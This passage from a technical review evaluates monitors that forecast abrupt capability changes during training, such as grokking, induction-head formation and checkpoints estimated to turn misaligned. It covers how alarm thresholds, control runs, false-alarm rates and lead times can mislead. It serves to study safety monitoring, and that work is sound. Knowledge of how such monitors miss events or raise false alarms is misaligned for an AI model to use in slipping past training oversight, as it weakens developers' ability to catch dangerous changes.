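| Signal | Error of a linear model of the network's answers | Loss and other signals that need no labels | Movement along seven trait directions |
| Alarm rule | Residual above 10 times the baseline in two windows | CUSUM, EWMA or Page–Hinkley above a threshold | Estimated misalignment above 6% |
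| Source of the threshold | Rule of thumb | Four control runs per network version | Separate calibration runs |
| Changes caught | 4 of 5, before the event | 9 of 26, within ten epochs of the onset | 20 of 24, at or before the event |
| Runs with false alarms | 6 of 12 | 2 to 7 of 13 | 0 of 12 |
| Median lead | 1,068 steps | Not reported | 0 steps |

The rows use slightly different rules for which alarms count. The grokking trial counted alarms raised before the model reached a fixed accuracy, Kakati accepted alarms before or after an estimated onset, and the misalignment trial accepted alarms at the same checkpoint as the event. If that last trial had required an earlier alarm, its score would have been 4 of 24.

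### Lead time over true alarms only

The median lead of 1,068 steps in the grokking trial covers only the four alarms that came in time. Including the late alarm lowers it to 574. The reported medians and intervals imply that the five leads were −226, 142, 574, about 1,562 and 2,426 steps.

Leaving late and missed alarms out of the lead-time calculation makes poor detectors look good. A very strict rule that reacts only to the slowest, most obvious transition may have an excellent median lead because its failures are excluded. A rule that always raises an alarm at step 1,000 would have had a lead of about 2,400 steps in the typical grokking run without measuring anything. Lead time therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and the number of misses.

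The same selection affects the lead-time law in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. The fit excludes the one network that learned to translate commands without triggering an alarm, but anyone using a detector would have to plan for such networks too.

One remedy is to report the share of all events that had at least a certain amount of warning, counting misses as failures. In the grokking trial, three of the five transitions had at least 500 steps of warning. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests alarms for when a driver takes over from an assistance system. It reports this share with a minimum of one second of warning, but its median lead time covers only the takeovers that triggered an alarm.

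Howe recommends reporting both lead time and how well the alarms rank the runs. His loss alarm, for example, ordered runs almost perfectly by when induction heads formed but gave hardly any warning.

### Too few control runs

The false-alarm rate is very uncertain when there are few control runs. Six false alarms in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate from 21% to 79%, and none in 12 runs is compatible with a rate as high as 26%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 control runs without a false alarm.

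The same problem affects the choice of threshold. If the threshold is the highest value seen in n control runs, a new run without the change has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it, assuming it behaves like the controls. With Kakati's four controls, this chance is 20%, and his extra margin of 10% lowers it by an unknown amount. A false-alarm rate of 5% would need 19 controls. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which studies monitors for robot failures, found that five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% threshold on a real robot, so it used a 50% target and reported no false-alarm rate for those runs.

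Howe requires at least five control runs in both the calibration and test data of every split. This prevents the worst errors, but zero false alarms in five runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 50%.

The kind of control runs used matters as much as how many there are. One of Howe's label-free signals for grokking at first had a lead of 34,200 steps, but it then gave false alarms on new runs in which the networks had learned the wrong structure. It had mostly been detecting the experimental changes Howe made to shift the timing of grokking, rather than grokking itself. If control runs differ from the others in some obvious way, such as having no weight decay, a detector of that difference can look like a detector of the transition.

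### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Picking an alarm threshold after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it is. In Nghiem and colleagues' test on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest trained on data from the smaller models had an AUROC of 0.83 but missed every dangerous checkpoint at the 6% threshold. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% would have cut the miss rate to 38% with no false positives. The researchers found that threshold using the test labels, so they present it only as a diagnosis, not as performance a user could expect.

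Their main test avoids this problem. They chose the 6% threshold on the calibration runs by predicting each seed from the other two, then applied it once to the new datasets. The grokking researchers did not tune their threshold on the test runs either, but they had no successful calibration from which to set a new one, and as a result the threshold raised no alarms on the old seeds. They also left out runs that generalised early, using a cutoff chosen after seeing when the runs generalised. Someone watching a live run could not apply that filter, because they would not yet know whether the run would generalise early.

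### False alarms per reading and per run

The misalignment trial had a 2% false positive rate per checkpoint, but no false alarms in safe runs. All five false positives came shortly before a run became dangerous, so counting by checkpoint treats every useful early warning as a mistake. If errors were independent, the same rate over 13 checkpoints would produce a false alarm in about 23% of safe runs.

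Counting false alarms per time interval can make a detector look better than counting them per monitoring window, which contains several intervals. The driving study set a threshold to give false alarms in 5% of short intervals. It measured false alarms in 5.3% of intervals but 10.0% of windows. For a training run, the rate per run is usually more useful, because a single false alarm is enough to make someone stop the run or test the model.

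## Forecasting induction heads from a precursor circuit

The monitors in these trials raised alarms without predicting when a transition would occur, and there were few control runs to show how often the alarms were wrong. Howe deliberately trained control runs, predicted the step at which each network would learn to copy repeated text, and tested the final rule on networks trained afterwards. These forecasts are possible because one of the induction circuit's two parts usually forms before the other.

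### Why the previous-token head usually forms first

An induction head can find the token to copy only if a previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded which token came before each position. Researchers score both heads from 0 to 1. The previous-token score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token just before the current one. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token it should copy, measured over the second copy of a repeated random sequence.

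The previous-token head doesn't depend on other heads, so it can improve on its own. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives one reason, with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer. The gradient of the first attention layer measures how much information each earlier token carries about each later one, so training moves attention toward the most informative earlier token. This is the previous token when each token depends only on the one before it.

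The other parts of the induction circuit learn slowly until the precursor forms. In the toy model of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the output is a product a × b × c of three learned parts, so the gradient on b is proportional to a × c. When all three parts are 0.1, a × c is 0.01. If a rises to 1 while c stays at 0.1, a × c is 0.1 and b learns ten times as fast.

The experiments in the same paper suggest that the real circuit also has three parts, the previous-token step, the matching of the current token to an earlier one, and the copying of the answer. The researchers trained small transformers to pick the right label from the context, and fixed some parts to behave correctly throughout training. With a perfect previous-token attention pattern, the loss still dropped suddenly. When they supplied the whole first-layer step, the drop took about 75,000 iterations instead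 of 200,000, but it was still sudden because matching and copying depend on each other. Induction therefore may not follow soon after a previous-token head forms. The delay depends on how quickly the network learns the other parts, which varied with the data in this task.

The previous-token head can also form last. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a simplified two-layer model in which the second layer's output had to be learned first, and the second layer's matching was then easier to learn than the previous-token step. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) similarly describes a simplified model on random Markov chains in which the second layer aligns before the first. In such networks, an alarm on the previous-token head would give little warning, so using it as a precursor requires checking the order in each setting.

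### A formula based on batch size and context size

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, gave a first version of the formula that dates induction heads before training starts. The formula in the retitled later version, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, is approximately

formation step ≈ 575,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

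where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is the context size in tokens. They fitted it to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To date each transition, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score and took the point where the first segment meets the second, which is roughly where the score starts to rise.

Induction heads form in about 23% fewer steps when the batch size doubles, and in about 35% fewer when the context size doubles. Formation still takes more tokens in both cases, because each step uses twice as many.

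The formula has no term for data statistics. When Aoyama and colleagues changed how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, the heads became stronger or weaker but formed at about the same time. The data instead affect whether heads form at all, and two quantities matter most:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context.
- Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

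In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four (the second A and the second E) have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5. If both values are too low, induction heads never form, but the formula still predicts a time for their formation.

The formula predicts the same step for every seed of a configuration because it doesn't take the seed as an input, even though the seed sets the initial parameters and can change the order of the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each, and their runs show how much variation between seeds the formula misses.

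| Batch size | Context size | Step from the formula | Typical step over three seeds | Typical variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 8% |

The formula is useful for planning, such as deciding when to save checkpoints more often. But for a single configuration it can be wrong by a third or more, which is larger than the differences between seeds. It also has no term for the learning rate.

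### Thirty networks and fifteen controls

Howe studied differences between seeds, which the formula does not account for. The main experiment trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token depends mostly on the one before it and some passages repeat later in the same text. The distance between a passage and its repeat varied. In an earlier design the distance was fixed, so networks could copy by position without learning induction.

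Thirty of the networks had two layers and identical settings, and differed only in their seeds. The other 15 were control runs that could not develop induction heads:

- Ten trained on the same language without any repeated passages, so induction was of no use to them.
- Five had only one layer, so they could not combine two heads.

At each evaluation, the monitor finds the highest previous-token score among the first-layer heads and raises an alarm when that score reaches 0.10. The event to be forecast is the first time the network meets the 2-nat criterion on repeated random text.

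All 30 two-layer networks learned induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came first every time. The lead time was usually between 825 and 1,125 steps, with a median of 975, or about 15% of the training up to the event. Networks with earlier alarms also learned induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 between the two times.

None of the 15 control runs raised an alarm. In the ten without repetition, the highest previous-token score stayed between 0.036 and 0.061. Howe had expected a previous-token head to form in these runs too and cause false alarms, but none did, because in this language the token before the current one helps only with repeated passages.

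### Equal ranking with far less notice

Howe's alarm on the training loss reached the same rank correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps. Howe chose its threshold, a loss of 2.077, as the best of many tried on the same runs, which a live monitor could not do. Even so, the alarm came 25 steps late in one case.

The two results are compatible because rank correlation does not measure how early an alarm comes. Suppose three networks learn induction at steps 5,700, 6,400 and 7,200. Alarms 50 steps before each of these would give a perfect rank correlation, and so would alarms 1,000 steps before. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

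Early changes in behaviour did not help predict the timing of the event either. The networks became slightly better at copying before the main jump, but the correlation between the timing of this improvement and that of the event was −0.03.

### Turning errors into intervals

A forecast of a single step is almost always wrong by some amount, so Howe added an interval with the split-conformal method, which uses the errors on past runs to estimate the error on the next one:

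1. Set aside some finished runs for calibration. Howe used 15.
2. Forecast the event in each of them, here as the alarm step plus 975, and record how far off the forecast was.
3. Sort the errors and choose one large enough to cover the desired share of runs. For 90% coverage with 15 runs, the standard choice is the largest error.
4. Add and subtract that error from every new forecast.

This gave intervals about 300 steps wide, centered 975 steps after the alarm. As with a threshold taken from the highest of several control runs, a new run's error has a 1 in 16 chance of exceeding the errors of all 15 calibration runs, whatever the shape of the error distribution. This assumes the new run resembles the calibration runs, an assumption that fails if someone changes the training recipe.

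The intervals contained the event in all 15 remaining runs, but this result is compatible with a true coverage as low as 78%. Howe does not count these runs as a blind test.

### Blind tests on new configurations

For the blind tests, Howe posted the alarm threshold and the interval to a public code repository before starting the new runs, then scored the results once. Posting them there is weaker than registering them with an independent body, but it makes later adjustments visible.

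The first test used a wider network and a language with less repetition. The interval contained the event in all ten runs, with a median lead of 1,012 steps. The second test used the original network on a new language with different token statistics. The interval contained the event in nine of ten runs, as expected for a 90% interval, and the median lead was 988 steps. No alarms occurred in the three control runs of each test.

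### A language designed to cause false alarms

The alarm's perfect record on control runs depended on the language, in which previous-token heads were useful only for induction. Howe then built a language in which each token had more than one possible pattern of successors, and the token before it determined which pattern applied. A network trained on this language benefits from a previous-token head even if it never learns induction.

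In ten control runs where the network could not develop induction, the alarm on the previous-token score went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted these false alarms. The control setup also took several attempts to build. One earlier language was too hard to learn, so training did not favor forming the head, and another had so much else to learn that induction did not appear within the allotted steps.

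The revised alarm also requires a small improvement in the network's copying of repeated text at the same evaluation. That improvement was unreliable alone too, briefly giving false alarms in two of ten runs. Together the two conditions gave no false alarms in the ten new control runs or in the ten earlier ones without repetition. In ten trap-language runs that did learn induction, the combined alarm ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

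The perfect ranking is a little puzzling, because early copying had no relation to timing in the first language. In the trap language the previous-token head forms early for other reasons, so the behavioural condition probably determines when the combined alarm goes off. Ten runs are too few to show whether this would hold more widely.

Ordinary text probably resembles the trap language more than the first language, because the next word often depends on more than the current word. A monitor for a real language model would therefore need the combined rule or something similar.

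### From a fixed offset to a proportion

The forecast that the event would come 975 steps after the alarm worked in both blind tests, but Howe doubted that it would always work and looked for conditions where it would fail. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would stretch a gap of 975 steps to more than 2,200, far outside the forecast interval, which ends at 1,125.

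The same number of training steps does not always produce the same amount of learning. With a lower learning rate, each step changes the parameters less, so both parts of the circuit take more steps to form. The first two blind tests changed the network's width and the language, which happened to leave the overall speed of learning about the same.

The alarm did come at a similar fraction of the way to the event, whatever the speed. Across 80 runs that covered both kinds of language and every configuration, it came at a median of 0.843 of the event step, and the fraction ranged from 0.739 to 0.898. Turned around, this gives

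event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. The test used five runs at a new learning rate, with the multiplier's range set in advance at 1.11 to 1.36. All five events fell inside the interval, with multipliers between 1.16 and 1.23, and the new control runs gave no false alarms.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,500 in a network trained with the usual settings and at step 12,500 in a second network trained with half the learning rate. The two rules then give these forecasts.

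| | Usual learning rate | Half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5,500 | 12,500 |
| Fixed offset | 6,475 (6,325 to 6,625) | 13,475 (13,325 to 13,625) |
| Proportional rule | 6,545 (6,105 to 7,480) | 14,875 (13,875 to 17,000) |

If the gap in the second network is 2.27 times the usual one, the event comes near step 14,700. The fixed offset then misses it by more than 1,000 steps, but the proportional interval contains it.

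The proportional interval is much wider, though. In the first network it spans 1,375 steps, while all 30 events in the main experiment fell within a range of 1,750 steps. Someone who had trained 30 networks with the same settings could give almost as narrow a range without a monitor. The fixed offset works better for a recipe that someone has run many times, and the proportional rule is more useful for a new one.

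The proportional rule also counts from step 0, so it has no clear meaning for an ability that the network can only begin to learn partway through training, for instance because the relevant data arrive late. Howe has no explanation for why the fraction is about 0.84, but suggests that different things the network could learn compete for its updates, which would lengthen the wait proportionally.

### The grokking benchmark

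Howe developed the scoring method earlier on 466 grokking runs, which included transformers trained on modular arithmetic and simple image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Some runs used an altered training recipe, and together the alterations changed the time to generalisation by a factor of up to about 100.

These alterations make the total size of the weights, a common signal, misleading. In Howe's companion paper, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, an extra term in the loss encouraged networks to group sums with the same answer. Their weights grew to two or three times the usual size, yet 22 of 30 networks still generalised within 50,000 epochs. When Howe forced 15 ordinary networks through the same sequence of weight sizes, none generalised. A monitor that had learned the usual relation between weight size and grokking would be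 wrong about the networks trained with the extra term.

On ordinary recipes, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the grokking delay, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. But when Howe calibrated forecasters only on ordinary runs and applied them to runs with an altered recipe, the median warning from weight size fell to zero, and the combined forecaster failed too. The features that had suppressed its false alarms described the usual state of the weights, which the altered recipe changed.

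A simpler probe, which measured only how much of the task's structure had appeared inside the network, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning. However, it raised false alarms on similar-looking networks that never generalised. Tuning a monitor to avoid false alarms on familiar runs therefore made it less reliable on unfamiliar ones, while the simpler probe worked on unfamiliar runs but its false alarms were harder to prevent.

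Howe avoided this problem by combining the structure probe with a check that the weights were in a range where generalisation was possible. Howe took the limits of that range from earlier experiments on why grokking happens, rather than fitting them to the monitored runs. On altered recipes, the combined method gave a median warning of 12,400 steps, with no misses. Fitted thresholds transferred less well. Those fitted on arithmetic did not work on image classification, and vice versa.

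Two other attempts failed. In one collection of arithmetic runs, no forecaster stayed below a 5% false-alarm rate, because the control networks, which had formed much of the right structure but could not generalise, showed more apparent progress than the successful networks did before generalising. The label-free signal with the 34,200-step lead failed a confirmation test that Howe had announced in advance. Spectral signals, including the density-matrix method, therefore warrant caution until someone tests them on control runs.

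### Public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

Howe also checked whether the previous-token head comes first in language models trained by other people, using five Pythia runs with between 70 million and 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the prefix-matching score was 0.019 and the models gained almost nothing from repeated text. At the next checkpoint, the prefix-matching score was 0.93 and the gain was 9.7 nats.

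In two generations of OLMo, another family of public models, the saved checkpoints also caught the intermediate state.

| Model | Training tokens | Previous-token score | Gain on repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats |

Both models had passed the 2-nat criterion by the next checkpoint, at 12 billion tokens for one and 21 billion for the other. The event could have happened at any time between checkpoints, so these results support the order of the two steps but give little information about lead time.

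The five Pythia runs can't be used to test forecasts for single runs either, because they all used the same batch size and context size and all learned induction between the same two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. The formula gives about step 410 for these settings, which is at least 100 steps too early.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine further runs for each of five model sizes, with new initial parameters and a new data order, so Howe's statement that the public suites have only one run per configuration is no longer quite true. They found that the models began to answer better than chance near step 1,000 whatever the seed. But these runs have the same checkpoint gap between steps 512 and 1,000, so they can't be used to tell which seed formed induction heads first.

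The Pythia checkpoints also show that an ability can fade. In the 70-million-parameter model, the prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training. A monitor that stops after the first event would miss this decline.

### One capability and one large run

Howe's forecasts cover only one ability, in two-layer networks and artificial languages. Induction is also unusually well understood. Before anyone built the monitor, researchers knew which circuit implements it and which part of that circuit tends to form first. Nobody has a comparable account of most abilities that worry safety researchers, and finding a precursor for one would take a separate study of how it works.

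The control runs are the strongest part of the study. The appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in any of the 33, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%.

Developers usually train each of the largest language models only once. A split-conformal interval with 90% coverage needs at least nine calibration runs, because with fewer, a new run has more than a 10% chance of having the largest error. One run is not enough to build that interval or to estimate how often the monitor gives false alarms.

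Smaller models could stand in for the missing runs. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no measurable effect on when induction heads form, so a developer could train many small models with the large model's batch size, context size and data, and calibrate the alarm on them. In the public models, the precursor signal also crossed the 0.10 threshold from the small networks before the ability appeared. But the failures to transfer in the grokking benchmark suggest that this approach may not work for other signals, and nobody has tested whether the 1.19 multiplier holds in a large model.

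Howe suggests that developers also build a library of control runs that lack either the data or the architecture an ability needs. Removing the data is difficult even for induction in natural text. Aoyama and colleagues note that passages of 1,024 tokens without a repeated pair are very rare, so they used a context of only 64 tokens to find enough of them. Removing every example that teaches a broader ability, such as deception, would be harder still.
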